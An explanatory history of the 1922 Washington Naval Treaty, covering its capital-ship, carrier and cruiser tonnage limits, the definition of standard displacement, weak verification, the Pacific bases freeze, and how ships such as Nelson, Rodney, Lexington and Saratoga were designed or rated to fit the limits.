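# The Washington Naval Treaty's tonnage limits and the warships designed to fit them

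## The naval race of 1921 and how warships were measured

The Washington Naval Treaty was an agreement among the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy to limit the size and number of their largest warships. Delegates signed it on 6 February 1922, at the end of a conference that had opened in Washington the previous November, and it stayed in force until 31 December 1936. One aim in its preamble, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), is "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". The treaty limited ships by tonnage and guns by calibre in inches, and naval architects spent much of the next fifteen years working out how capable a warship they could design within a fixed tonnage.

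### What the ships were for

Battleships carried the heaviest guns and thickest armour afloat, and their main purpose was to fight other battleships. The American naval officer Alfred Mahan had linked national power to sea trade and sea trade to naval strength. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* recounts that the accepted theory was that navies existed to fight decisive battles between large ships. A writer in a discussion of arms limitation published by the U.S. Naval Institute explained that once a side had disposed of the enemy's fleet, it could destroy the enemy's commerce and protect its own.

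Battlecruisers had guns of battleship size but usually gave up armour for speed, so that they could scout in strength and run down smaller ships. Battleships and battlecruisers were together called capital ships. Cruisers were smaller, fast and long-ranged. They patrolled trade routes, raided the enemy's trade routes and scouted for the battle fleet. Destroyers attacked large ships with torpedoes and screened their own fleet against torpedo attack. Submarines had nearly cut off Britain's merchant shipping during the First World War. Aircraft carriers were new, and most officers in 1921 expected their aircraft to scout and to report where the battleships' shells landed.

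Warships differed greatly in size from one type to another. Rough averages can be calculated from a table of the three largest fleets in the Taranaki Daily News' *Effect on Industry* (1921). America's 16 battleships averaged about 27,000 tons and its 260 destroyers about 1,200. Britain's 6 battlecruisers averaged about 29,000 tons, its 44 light cruisers 4,300, and its 98 submarines under 900.

### Tons and inches

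A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water. That weight is its displacement, and the navies of the 1920s counted it in long tons of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kg). For a designer the useful thing about displacement is that everything aboard has to come out of it:

displacement = hull + armour + engines + guns and ammunition + fuel and stores

A warship's weight roughly tracks its fighting power. If the total weight is fixed, fitting larger guns means taking weight from the armour or engines, because the guns need heavier turrets, heavier shells and a stronger hull. If the total can grow, the designer can fit larger guns without giving up armour or speed, but a longer hull needs more armour to cover it and more power to drive it, which adds still more weight. A good designer can do more with 30,000 tons than a bad one, but nobody can fit the guns, protection and speed of a 40,000-ton ship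 into half the weight.

Calibre is the inside diameter of a gun barrel. Shells of similar shape weigh roughly in proportion to the cube of their diameter, so a small increase in calibre makes a shell much heavier. A 16-inch shell weighs about 50% more than a 14-inch shell and about eight times as much as an 8-inch shell.

Negotiators cared about the power to win a sea battle, but they limited tons and inches as measurable proxies for it. A qualitative limit caps the tonnage of a single battleship or the calibre of a gun in inches. A quantitative limit caps a whole fleet's total tonnage or number of ships. Either limit alone leaves an obvious loophole. With only a fleet total, a navy can put its tonnage into a few giant ships, and with only a limit per ship, it can build as many ships of the maximum size as it can afford.

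The American delegation used tonnage to compare whole navies as well as individual ships, treating the tonnage of a navy's capital ships as a measure of its strength. According to Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, its naval experts had advised that capital-ship tonnage "may fairly be taken to measure the relative strength of navies" (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, official print of the opening speeches).

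Both substitutions were open to dispute at the time. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) reports that the American delegates objected to the first because their ships had to carry a great deal of fuel to cross the Pacific, while an Italian ship built for the Mediterranean could put the same weight into guns and armour. The treaty answered this objection by using "standard displacement", which leaves fuel out. As for the second, the war had produced no decisive battle between capital ships. A U.S. Naval Institute history of the naval treaties describes how Colonel Billy Mitchell of the US Army Air Service was loudly insisting that bombs could sink battleships. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, thought the age of the capital ship was over. Most admirals disagreed, and the conference followed them in measuring navies by their capital ships.

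### Three building programmes

The American programme of 1916 consisted of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world" and kept the programme going after the armistice, arguing that a United States outside the League of Nations would have to arm itself. In 1919 he asked for more ships, a plan that Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, put at over 50 first-line ships, but Congress did not support it. By November 1921, according to The Spectator (1921), the yards had finished one battleship of the 1916 programme, and some of the others were between 60 and 80 per cent complete.

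Japan's navy wanted an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Costlow (2022) explains in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* that the idea was older than the war, and that in its original form no ship was to be more than eight years old. Taken literally, that rule required two new capital ships a year indefinitely. The Japanese parliament authorised the programme in 1920. By the time of the conference, the new battleship *Nagato* was in service, her sister *Mutsu* was afloat, four more capital ships were on the slipways, and the yards had gathered material for another two.

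Britain had the largest fleet, but much of it was ageing, and only its newest capital ship, the battlecruiser *Hood*, had been built with the lessons of the war in mind. In August 1921 the House of Commons passed estimates for four new capital ships. *The British Naval Programme* (The Dominion, 1921) records that most critics in the debate wanted the government to trim the programme or wait for the Washington talks. Leo Amery, speaking for the Admiralty, replied that the United States would have twelve ships of over 43,000 tons each by 1925 and Japan eight new ones, so four British ships could hardly provoke anybody. The Admiralty planned to follow these four ships with four battleships carrying 18-inch guns.

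### Why each government wanted out

The strain was most visible in Japan. Its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all state spending, according to the historian John Maurer's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest. The economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921. A Dutch naval staff file, summarised in Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022), gives slightly different figures but also shows heavy military spending, with the army and navy together taking 49 per cent of the 1921–22 budget. For 1922–23 the government proposed to cut the navy's budget from 499 million yen to 394 million. Japan's finance minister said a late reduction in the navy's figure would not affect the eight-eight programme, but the Dutch officers did not believe him.

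Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and the programme's chief sponsor, had won the cabinet's approval for the ships and would lead Japan's delegation in Washington. When he learned of the American invitation, he remarked privately that "there was no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he got the opportunity. He also complained that national wealth had not kept pace with naval spending, and said he was at his wit's end.

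British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921. In 1919 the cabinet had told the armed services to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years, and the newspapers of Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere, which usually supported the navy, were now campaigning against spending on battleships. Lloyd George did not want to give up Britain's lead at sea. But in December 1920 he told colleagues that a decision to compete with the United States would be the biggest since 1914, and conceivably bigger than the one made then. He also worried that Washington might retaliate by demanding harsh terms on Britain's war debt. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the worst outcome for Britain was a continued race in which the Royal Navy could finish only third.

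The United States could afford the race better than any other country. Japan's economy was less than a fifth the size of America's. But the administration lacked support in Congress. The country was in recession, and Senator William Borah of Idaho had introduced a resolution calling on the president to invite Britain and Japan to talks on cutting naval programmes. Congress passed it overwhelmingly. President Warren Harding, who had taken office calling for a big navy, gave way and sent the invitations, but he did not give up on the ships. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Senate's foreign relations chairman and one of the American delegates, expected Britain and Japan to refuse whatever Washington proposed and take the blame. Harding told a friendly journalist that in that case, "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

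Costlow argues from this history that the conference mostly ratified what governments had already decided. The argument is strong for Japan, because the minister responsible for the fleet thought it could not be built. It is weaker for Britain and the United States, because the Commons had voted money for four ships three months before the conference, and Harding meant to use a foreign refusal to push the American programme through Congress. All three governments were looking for a way to stop building, but none wanted to stop alone, and Japanese and American yards were still at work when the delegates met.

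### Hughes's proposal of 12 November 1921

The US Navy's General Board, its senior advisory body, had wanted a much less strict agreement. According to Kansas State University, the board proposed letting the powers finish most of the ships they had begun, with limits of 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes rejected that proposal in favour of a plan to stop building at once, which he kept secret until the conference opened. A historian quoted in Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) credits him with keeping the naval officers' support without letting them take control.

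When Hughes addressed the delegates in Memorial Continental Hall on 12 November, he proposed that the powers stop building capital ships for at least ten years. The delegates had expected a speech of welcome. He also proposed basing what each power would keep on its existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions about armaments, he said, and the time for resolutions had passed. He argued against a slower or better-regulated race because "one program inevitably leads to another", with each navy claiming the right to match whatever another built.

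He then named the ships each country would give up. The United States would scrap fifteen old battleships and all fifteen capital ships it had under construction, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Britain would give up nineteen older ships and its four new ones, which it had not yet laid down. Japan would scrap *Mutsu*, ten older ships and the six ships it was building or collecting material for, and would abandon eight more that it had only planned. The totals below come from *Disarmament* (1921), a cable report in the Taranaki Daily News, with one misprinted Japanese figure corrected from the official text.

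| | Capital ships to scrap | Tons given up | Capital ships kept | Tons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 845,740 | 18 | 500,650 |
| Britain | 19, plus 4 not begun | 583,375 | 22 | 604,450 |
| Japan | 17 | 448,928 | 10 | 299,700 |
| Total | 66, plus 4 not begun | 1,878,043 | 50 | 1,404,800 |

By this count, the three navies would lose 57 per cent of their capital-ship tonnage, counting ships built, under construction or ordered. Britain would at first keep more tonnage than the United States because more of its ships were old. As replacements came in, both navies would reach 500,000 tons, with Japan at 300,000.

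Hughes's plan limited both the size of individual ships and the total tonnage of each fleet. No replacement capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, which, as The Spectator noted, was less than the *Hood* displaced. The United States and Britain could each have 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, and Japan could have 270,000. Replacements for these ships could carry no gun above 8 inches. Submarines and aircraft carriers had separate totals in the same proportions. Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft, arguing that a country could readily adapt commercial aeroplanes for war.

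The powers would tell one another the name, tonnage and building dates of each new ship. The proposal also required them all to determine tonnage by the same rules, but it did not set them out.

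## What the 1922 treaty limited and how it defined a ton

The treaty kept most of Hughes's plan for capital ships, gave the navies more aircraft carriers than he had proposed, and dropped his totals for everything smaller. The text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922) has 24 articles. Detailed rules cover which ships each navy could keep, how to scrap the others, when to build replacements and how to weigh them. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, the date that the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives for the exchange of ratifications. These were its main limits, in long tons:

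| | Largest new ship | Largest gun | Total for the United States and Britain, each | Total for Japan | Total for France and Italy, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 | 16 inches | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 (two could be 33,000) | 8 inches | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 |
| All other warships | 10,000 | 8 inches | none | none | none |

### Capital ships

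The capital-ship totals in Article IV are all multiples of 35,000 tons, the most that Article V allowed for a new ship. They equal fifteen ships of that size each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), noted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that France and Italy could instead divide their tonnage among more, smaller ships.

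The American, British and Japanese totals are 5 per cent higher than Hughes had proposed because of a dispute over the *Mutsu*. He had listed her for scrapping as an unfinished ship, but the Japanese delegates replied that she had entered service a few weeks earlier. According to Naval Gazing, schoolchildren had given much of the money for her, and scrapping her would have hurt public morale. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the older *Settsu* instead. To compensate, the United States could finish two battleships that were over 90 per cent complete, and would then scrap two old ones. Britain had no battleships under construction, so it could build two of up to 35,000 tons and would scrap four old ones when the new ships were ready.

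The size limits applied only to new ships, so Britain kept the 41,200-ton *Hood*. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to an old ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but only France and Italy could also strengthen its side armour or fit larger guns.

The treaty kept Hughes's ten-year pause in building, with exceptions. No party could lay down a capital ship before 12 November 1931, except for Britain's two and some new tonnage that France and Italy could begin in 1927 and 1929. After the pause, a navy could lay down a new ship seventeen years after the old one was completed, and replace the old one after twenty. According to Salmond, Britain would begin two ships in 1931, two in 1932, one in 1933 and so on, and have fifteen capital ships by 1942. A navy that lost a ship by accident could replace it immediately.

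The scrapping rules made it hard to hide a ship in reserve. By February 1924, six months after the treaty took effect, each navy had to strip its surplus ships of guns, ammunition, torpedoes, rangefinders and radio. It also had to remove either the engines or both the conning tower and the side armour. By February 1925 it had to sink the hulls or break them up, though it could keep one at a time as a gunnery target. Other articles prevented other ways of evading the fleet totals. A party could not sell or give a warship to another navy or, in wartime, take over a ship its yards were building for a foreign customer. In peacetime it could not prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships, except by stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

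### Aircraft carriers

Hughes had suggested 80,000 tons of carriers each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. The other delegates started from the number of ships they wanted and found those totals too small. *Cruiser Maximum*, a January 1922 Auckland Star report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, describes the bargaining. The Italian representative said that Italy's allowance was enough for only one carrier and that it needed two to keep one always in service. Admiral Kato asked for three ships totalling 81,000 tons, or 27,000 tons each. France wanted three of 20,000 tons, two for European waters and one for its colonies. The United States and Britain were each allowed 135,000 tons, enough for five ships of 27,000 tons.

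Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, reminded the meeting that carriers were still experimental. Article VIII therefore let a navy replace any carrier it had owned or been building in November 1921, regardless of the ship's age. Article IX let each party build up to two carriers of 33,000 tons within its total carrier tonnage. To save money, it could convert them from capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap.

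The treaty also limited carriers' guns, to prevent a navy from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier. A carrier with guns above 6 inches could mount no more than ten guns above 5 inches, or eight if it exceeded 27,000 tons, not counting anti-aircraft guns. The treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons built for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft, so carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count against any navy's carrier total.

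### Why cruisers had no total

The treaty defined any new warship other than a carrier as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or had a gun above 8 inches. Such a ship fell under the building pause and counted against the navy's battleship tonnage. A navy had little reason to use that tonnage on a ship of 15,000 or 20,000 tons when it could have one of 35,000. It could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked within both limits.

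Hughes had also wanted to limit the total tonnage of these ships, but the powers could not agree on limits. According to Naval Gazing, this was because Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. Hughes had offered Britain 450,000 tons for cruisers and destroyers together. Seventy cruisers of the average size of British light cruisers in 1921 would have used about 300,000 tons of that, but 70 cruisers of 10,000 tons each would have needed 700,000.

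Salmond gives a different explanation, centred on submarines. The British delegation proposed to abolish them, arguing that a country with a submarine fleet would inevitably use it against civilians. When the proposal failed, the British said they could not accept a limit on the ships they would need to hunt submarines. During the war, Britain had kept at least 3,000 vessels in service against an average of nine or ten German submarines operating near the British coast at any one time.

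According to a December 1921 cable report in Papers Past, France demanded the right to 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other auxiliary ships. Hughes had offered the same submarine tonnage to the United States and Britain, whose battle fleets were to be three times the size of France's. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, answered that unless France accepted less, Britain would insist on building as many submarines and auxiliaries as it wanted. Italy and Japan took the same position.

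France was not solely to blame. The U.S. Naval Institute's 1927 article *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* notes that Italy and Japan also opposed abolishing submarines, as did the United States to some extent. Salmond's account is also the British case, since he belonged to the British Empire's delegation. Britain would probably have resisted a tight cruiser limit even without the submarine dispute, which gave it a respectable reason to refuse. The omission soon worried Congress. In December 1922, according to the cable report *Disarmament*, a House committee asked President Harding to call a new conference on ships under 10,000 tons because some countries were planning larger programmes of the types the treaty had left free.

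The limits on a single cruiser were easier to agree on. The plan in Harding and Hughes already had the 8-inch gun limit but set no maximum tonnage for a cruiser. Naval Gazing traces the 10,000-ton limit to Britain's *Hawkins* class, large cruisers with 7.5-inch guns designed in 1915. Their weights fit this explanation. In an answer printed in UK Parliament's *Washington Standard Tonnage*, A. V. Alexander, the First Lord of the Admiralty, put the original design at about 9,000 tons by the treaty's measure. Later additions had brought the four ships to between 9,770 and 9,996 tons. The limit was therefore just high enough for some of Britain's largest cruisers. It was more than twice the weight of Britain's average light cruiser, and a navy could build every new cruiser up to it.

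### Standard displacement

These limits all applied to a ship's standard displacement, which Part 4 of Chapter II defines as the weight of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". It includes the guns, ammunition, stores, food and drinking water that the ship would carry in war, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Feed water is the fresh water that boilers turn into steam, and the reserve replaces what leaks away.

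The treaty used long tons, so the 35,000-ton limit equals 35,560 metric tons. Its common definition of tonnage applied only to ships completed later. Ships already in service kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, so the treaty's lists of old battleships mix figures from several national methods.

The American objection about fuel for the Pacific ruled out counting any fixed share of a ship's fuel and stores, whether half, two-thirds or all of it. To use made-up figures, suppose the limit is 10,000 tons with all fuel included. An American cruiser that carries 2,500 tons of oil has 7,500 tons left for its hull, engines, armour and guns, while an Italian cruiser that carries 1,000 tons for the Mediterranean has 9,000. If fuel isn't counted, both designers have 10,000 tons. The American ship still needs a bigger hull to hold its oil, so Naval Gazing judges that it would remain weaker,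 but by much less.

The drawback is that no ship ever went to sea in this condition. HMS *Suffolk*, a British treaty cruiser, weighed 10,000 tons by the treaty's definition. By the measure that the Royal Navy had used before the conference, which included part of the fuel, she weighed 11,200 tons, according to UK Parliament. Her tanks could hold roughly 3,400 tons of oil, so her full-load weight was about:

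10,000 tons standard + 3,500 tons of oil and reserve feed water = 13,500 tons

Fully loaded, the ship weighed about a third more than its treaty tonnage, but it was legal. Any comparison between a treaty limit and a ship's reported weight has to use standard displacement for both, or a ship that complies can appear to exceed the limit.

### Reports and inspection

For each new capital ship or carrier, Part 3 of Chapter II required a navy to tell the others which ship the new one would replace, when the government had authorised it and when its keel was laid. The navy also had to report the new ship's standard displacement, waterline length, greatest beam (width) and mean draught (depth of the hull below the waterline), both when it laid the ship down and when it completed her.

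Those dimensions gave other navies a rough check on the tonnage. Seawater weighs one long ton per 35 cubic feet, so with measurements in feet:

displacement = length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

The block coefficient is the share of a rectangular box of the ship's length, beam and draught that the underwater hull fills. For a battleship 700 feet long and 106 feet wide, with a draught of 30 feet and a coefficient of 0.55, the formula gives 34,980 tons. With a coefficient of 0.60, the same dimensions give 38,160 tons, and the treaty did not require navies to report the coefficient. A false draught was also hard to expose. On a hull this size, each inch of draught represents about 125 tons, so understating the draught by a foot would hide about 1,500 tons. A foreign officer who saw the ship lying deeper than her declared draught could not tell whether the difference was excess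 weight or fuel.

Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could use false draught figures to hide that a ship was perhaps 30 per cent overweight before the cheating became obvious. That seems high for a battleship, since it would mean hiding about seven feet of draught on this hull.

Cruisers lacked even this check, because a party did not have to report the ones it built for itself. Hughes's plan had required notice of new cruisers and destroyers, including their tonnage, but the requirement disappeared along with the totals. Under Article XVI, if a British yard built a cruiser for a country outside the treaty, Britain had to send the other parties the ship's tonnage and dimensions, but it could build an identical ship for the Royal Navy without reporting it. Later treaties extended the reporting to smaller ships.

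The treaty gave no one the right to board another country's ships and measure them. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators of any of the interwar naval treaties had considered an inspection body. Governments relied on one another's good faith and on their naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies abroad. The treaty set no penalties for violations, but by custom a party that detected one could consider itself released from the treaty. By contrast, the victors of the First World War had sent commissions to inspect Germany's disarmament.

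The study concluded that the parties had honoured the naval treaties and that countries complied better with agreements they had negotiated than with ones imposed on them. The first conclusion is out of date, since several cruisers were well over the limit. Even this careful study accepted the declared tonnages more than thirty years after the treaty ended, which shows how little outsiders could learn from them.

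### The freeze on Pacific bases

A tonnage ratio does not reflect where the fleets would have to fight. Japan's naval staff had calculated that it needed 70 per cent of American strength to win in the western Pacific, and Hughes offered 60. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew that Tokyo would accept 60 if it had to, as a reader's comment under the Naval Gazing article notes. Japan accepted, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to turn their Pacific islands into naval bases that could threaten Japan, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains.

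Article XIX put the promise into effect by freezing bases as they stood in February 1922. In the areas it covered, the three powers could not build new bases or fortifications, add repair facilities for warships or strengthen coast defences. The freeze applied to the American Philippines, Guam and Aleutians, to British Hong Kong, and to Japanese Formosa (now Taiwan) and several Japanese island chains, including the Kuriles and the Bonins. The freeze did not cover Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand or Japan's main islands. It applied to British possessions only east of the 110° east meridian, so Singapore, at about 104°, was also exempt.

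Salmond said the clause was meant to keep the three powers at their existing effective distance from one another. A fleet needs docks, fuel and repairs, so a new base near the enemy would have shortened that distance. The clause helped Japan considerably, since an American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific from Hawaii and fight without a modern base nearby. An American critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) dismissed the argument over the ratio as a distraction that hid Japan's real aim, and said Japan had won "an unprecedented naval victory".

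Compliance was even harder to judge on remote islands than in shipyards. In the late 1920s and the 1930s, American officers suspected Japan of fortifying the Pacific islands it had taken over from Germany, which no foreign naval observer could visit. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found no support for this suspicion in Japanese records. According to the agency, officers who had at first scorned inspection came to want it, and their belief that Japan was cheating made them doubt that it would keep any treaty.

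### Changing the treaty and ending it

Under Article XXI, a party that thought changed circumstances had affected its naval security could call the others to a conference, but any amendment needed unanimous agreement. The United States was also to arrange a conference eight years after the treaty took effect to consider whether technical developments required changes. Article XXII let a country at war suspend most of its obligations if it judged that the war affected its naval defence.

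Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. To end it on that date, a party had to give notice by the end of 1934. Otherwise, the treaty would continue until two years after a party gave notice. All the parties had to meet within a year of any notice.

No country could leave on its own, because one party's notice ended the treaty for all five. This rule followed from the ratios, since Britain and the United States were unlikely to stay at 525,000 tons while Japan built freely. The two-year notice period gave the others time to plan their own ships while the limits still bound the country that wanted to leave. But the rule also let any one government, including one with a much smaller fleet than the American or British, end the treaty without giving a reason.

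## Battleships and aircraft carriers fitted to the limits, 1922–1930

Of the five countries that signed the treaty, only Britain started new battleships between 1922 and 1930. The United States and Japan turned unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, and the navies began modernising the old battleships that the treaty let them keep.

Navies had three ways to get a more capable ship despite the treaty limits. Designers could save weight, so that the ship actually stayed under the limit. A navy could also read a clause generously and argue that a heavier or longer-ranged ship was still legal, or it could give the other parties a false tonnage. If all the facts had been known, the other parties could not have objected to saved weight. They would have disputed a generous reading over the treaty's wording, and a navy could not have defended a false figure.

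### Nelson and Rodney

The Admiralty had already planned much larger ships, including battleships with 18-inch guns that would have displaced about 48,500 tons, when the treaty allowed it two battleships of 35,000 tons. Eustace Tennyson-d'Eyncourt, the director of naval construction, drew on these plans for *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which British yards built between 1922 and 1927. He kept the thick armour and gave each ship nine 16-inch guns, the largest the treaty permitted.

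*Nelson*'s designer gave up speed. The power a ship needs rises at least as fast as the cube of its speed, so a slower ship needs much less machinery. *Nelson* needed 45,000 horsepower to reach 23 knots, while the American battlecruisers of the time needed 180,000 to reach 33.

The next saving came from shortening the part of the ship that needed armour. Most battleships had turrets at both ends, so their thick armour had to cover the magazines at both ends and the engines between them. *Nelson* had three triple turrets, all ahead of the bridge, with their magazines close together. Placing the boilers behind the engines shortened the armoured section further. For a rough idea of the saving, assume a side belt 20 feet high and an armoured deck 90 feet wide. Steel weighs about 41 pounds per square foot for each inch of thickness, and over the magazines *Nelson* had a 14-inch belt and a 6.25-inch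 deck. Each foot of armoured length then weighs:

belt, both sides: 14 × 41 × 20 × 2 = 22,960 pounds

deck: 6.25 × 41 × 90 = 23,060 pounds

total: about 46,000 pounds, or 20.5 tons

On these figures, making the armoured section 50 feet shorter saves about 1,000 tons.

Outside that section the designers used almost no armour, because medium plate would not stop a heavy shell and would still weigh a lot. They also sloped the belt outward at the top, 18 degrees from the vertical. A shell falling at 15 degrees would pass through 14.5 inches of steel in a vertical 14-inch belt, but 16.7 inches in the sloped one. The slope therefore put 15 per cent more steel in the shell's path while making the belt only about 5 per cent heavier.

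Smaller weight savings came from aluminium fittings, fir decks instead of teak, and a bridge protected only against splinters. Some weight-saving measures caused trouble later. The navy replaced the fir decks with teak within a few years, and the triple turrets, which weighed less than twin turrets for the same number of guns, had early problems with their loading machinery.

*Nelson* displaced 33,300 tons and *Rodney* 33,730, which put them 1,700 and 1,270 tons under the limit. A designer facing a hard limit has good reason to leave a margin, because a yard cannot easily take hundreds of tons out of a finished battleship. A popular nickname for the ships was the "Cherry Tree" class, because Washington had cut them down.

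The torpedo protection is harder to classify. Each side of the ship had an empty compartment inside the hull, then a compartment for water, then a bulkhead 1.5 inches thick. The empty space let the explosion expand, and the water spread the shock and slowed fragments. The system was 12 feet deep, and its designers expected it to withstand 750 pounds of TNT. The navy did not count the water towards standard displacement, the treaty's measure of weight without fuel or reserve feed water.

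The water in the compartments was neither fuel nor feed water, and the treaty's definition included equipment and stores "intended to be carried in war", so a strict reader would probably have counted it. The argument for leaving it out was that the compartments could stay dry until they were needed. Naval Gazing, in a comment under the article, calls keeping them dry a "decent dodge".

If the water filled a layer 4 feet thick, 25 feet high and 400 feet long on each side of the ship, it weighed about 2,300 tons. These dimensions are a guess, but counting that much water would have put both *Nelson* and *Rodney* over the 35,000-ton limit. Their low tonnage therefore came mostly from saving weight and partly from a generous reading of the treaty.

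### Rebuilding old battleships and raising their guns

A navy could add 3,000 tons of protection to an old ship as bulges and thicker decks. Bulges are extra compartments along the outside of the hull that set off a torpedo before it reaches the ship's vital parts. Naval Gazing points out that thicker decks also helped against shells falling steeply at long range, a benefit the delegates seem not to have noticed.

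The same clause banned changes to side armour and to the "calibre, number or general type of mounting" of the main guns, with some exceptions for France and Italy. It did not mention how high a gun could point.

That omission mattered because elevation largely determines range. Without air resistance, range varies with the sine of twice the angle, so raising a gun's maximum elevation from 15 to 30 degrees would add 73 per cent to its range. The real gain is smaller, but a ship that can fire from beyond its opponent's reach has a large advantage. Aircraft were also making long range more useful, because their crews could see where distant shells landed. The US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics was asking for higher elevation for this reason as early as 1922, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025).

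The dispute over gun elevation began with a mistaken American claim. In December 1922 American officers told a Senate committee that modernisation would give the British fleet a range of 30,000 yards, against 20,000 for their own, according to a cable report in Papers Past. Secretary of State Hughes repeated in a speech that Britain had increased the elevation of the guns on many of its ships. *Naval Gun Elevations*, also in Papers Past, reports that Britain formally denied changing the elevation on any capital ship since it first entered service, and that Hughes withdrew the statement. Navy Department officials admitted the error but said that the British fleet still had a 3,000-yard advantage over thirteen of the American ships.

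Congress had already voted $6.5 million to increase the guns' elevation, and the navy wanted to go ahead with the work on the thirteen ships. In 1924 Admiral Coontz, who commanded the fleet, reported that the ships needed higher gun elevation, modern machinery and anti-aircraft guns to have anything like adequate value in war (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute, *Great Britain*, 1924). Hughes did not think the treaty forbade the change, but according to Papers Past's *Gun Elevations* he was reluctant to set an example that other navies would follow.

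Britain thought the treaty forbade increasing gun elevation. In July 1924 a Foreign Office minister told the Commons that the government had made representations to the United States, and was making them to Japan, about both gun elevation and spending to increase a ship's radius of action (Hansard, 1924). By January 1925, according to Papers Past's *Divergent Opinion*, Hughes was telling Congress that Japan agreed with the American reading. Naval Gazing reverses the positions, saying that the Americans at first treated increased elevation as banned and the British disagreed, but the record from 1924 and 1925 contradicts this.

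Both readings had support in the text. The clause opened by banning any reconstruction except for defence against air and submarine attack, and a longer-ranged gun is not a defence against either. But if that sentence banned every other change, the drafters had no need to add a list of forbidden changes to guns. The list covered the general type of mounting, and a turret altered to let its guns point higher is still the same type. The American reading was reasonable, though it let navies increase the fighting power of their ships, which the clause was supposed to hold roughly constant.

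President Calvin Coolidge told reporters that he opposed raising the guns whether or not "a technical construction of the treaty" allowed it (Coolidge, 1925, *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*). He thought arms limitation depended on public support, and that weakening that support would eventually destroy the treaties. The navy later raised the guns on some of its older battleships anyway, over British objections.

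The original mistake was also hard to correct. In January 1928 the American government had to deny again that Britain had raised its guns. *British Navy* (1928), in the Wairarapa Daily Times, reports that London received the statement with relief. The treaty's reporting rules did not cover alterations to old ships, so a false rumour could last for years.

### Lexington and Saratoga

While Coolidge was declining to use a technical reading of the treaty for guns, the US Navy was relying on a weaker technical reading for its carriers. It had chosen to convert two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, under the exception that allowed carriers of 33,000 tons. As battlecruisers they would have displaced 43,500 tons each. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* describes a preliminary plan from February 1922 that gave the converted ship 33,000 tons by the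 treaty's definition and 38,830 tons in normal condition, which included some fuel.

The navy's designers could not meet the lower figure. They expected each ship to displace nearly 36,000 tons by the treaty's definition. Halving the engine power would have solved the problem, but it would have reduced speed by about 7 knots, which the navy considered unacceptable. Instead, the navy claimed the 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for extra protection on old ships.

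| What the clause covers | How *Lexington* and *Saratoga* compare |
|---|---|
| "Retained" capital ships or aircraft carriers | The navy would have had to scrap both hulls if it had not converted them |
| Reconstruction of "existing tonnage" | The hulls existed, but the yards did not finish either ship until 1927 |
| Bulges and deck armour against air and submarine attack | The ships had torpedo protection, but smaller engines would also have removed the excess |
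| An increase of up to 3,000 tons | The navy used all of it before the ships had entered service |

Applying the 3,000-ton reconstruction allowance to these two carriers fits the treaty badly. The clause does mention carriers, and turning a half-built battlecruiser into a carrier is a kind of reconstruction. But Article IX already covered these conversions and limited each ship to 33,000 tons. If a navy could add the allowance while first building a ship, the allowance would just have raised that limit. The treaty also required navies to rate any ship completed later at its actual standard displacement, which for these two was 36,000 tons.

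The navy nevertheless listed them at 33,000 tons for most of their careers, "with an asterisk", as Naval Gazing puts it. According to Naval Officer's *Carrier Evolution IV*, it also counted only 66,000 tons for the pair toward its carrier total of 135,000, which left 69,000 for new ships. Their real weight would have left 63,000. No other party to the treaty challenged this reading. The listed tonnage was wrong, but the navy had a legal argument for it and noted the exception, so this was a very generous reading that came close to misreporting.

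The treaty had allowed conversions to save money. Finishing each ship as a carrier would cost an estimated $22.4 million, against $27.1 million for a new carrier, but the navy had already spent $6.7 million on each hull. The two resulting carriers could exceed 34 knots and operate large numbers of aircraft, and years of exercises with them convinced the navy that big carriers were valuable.
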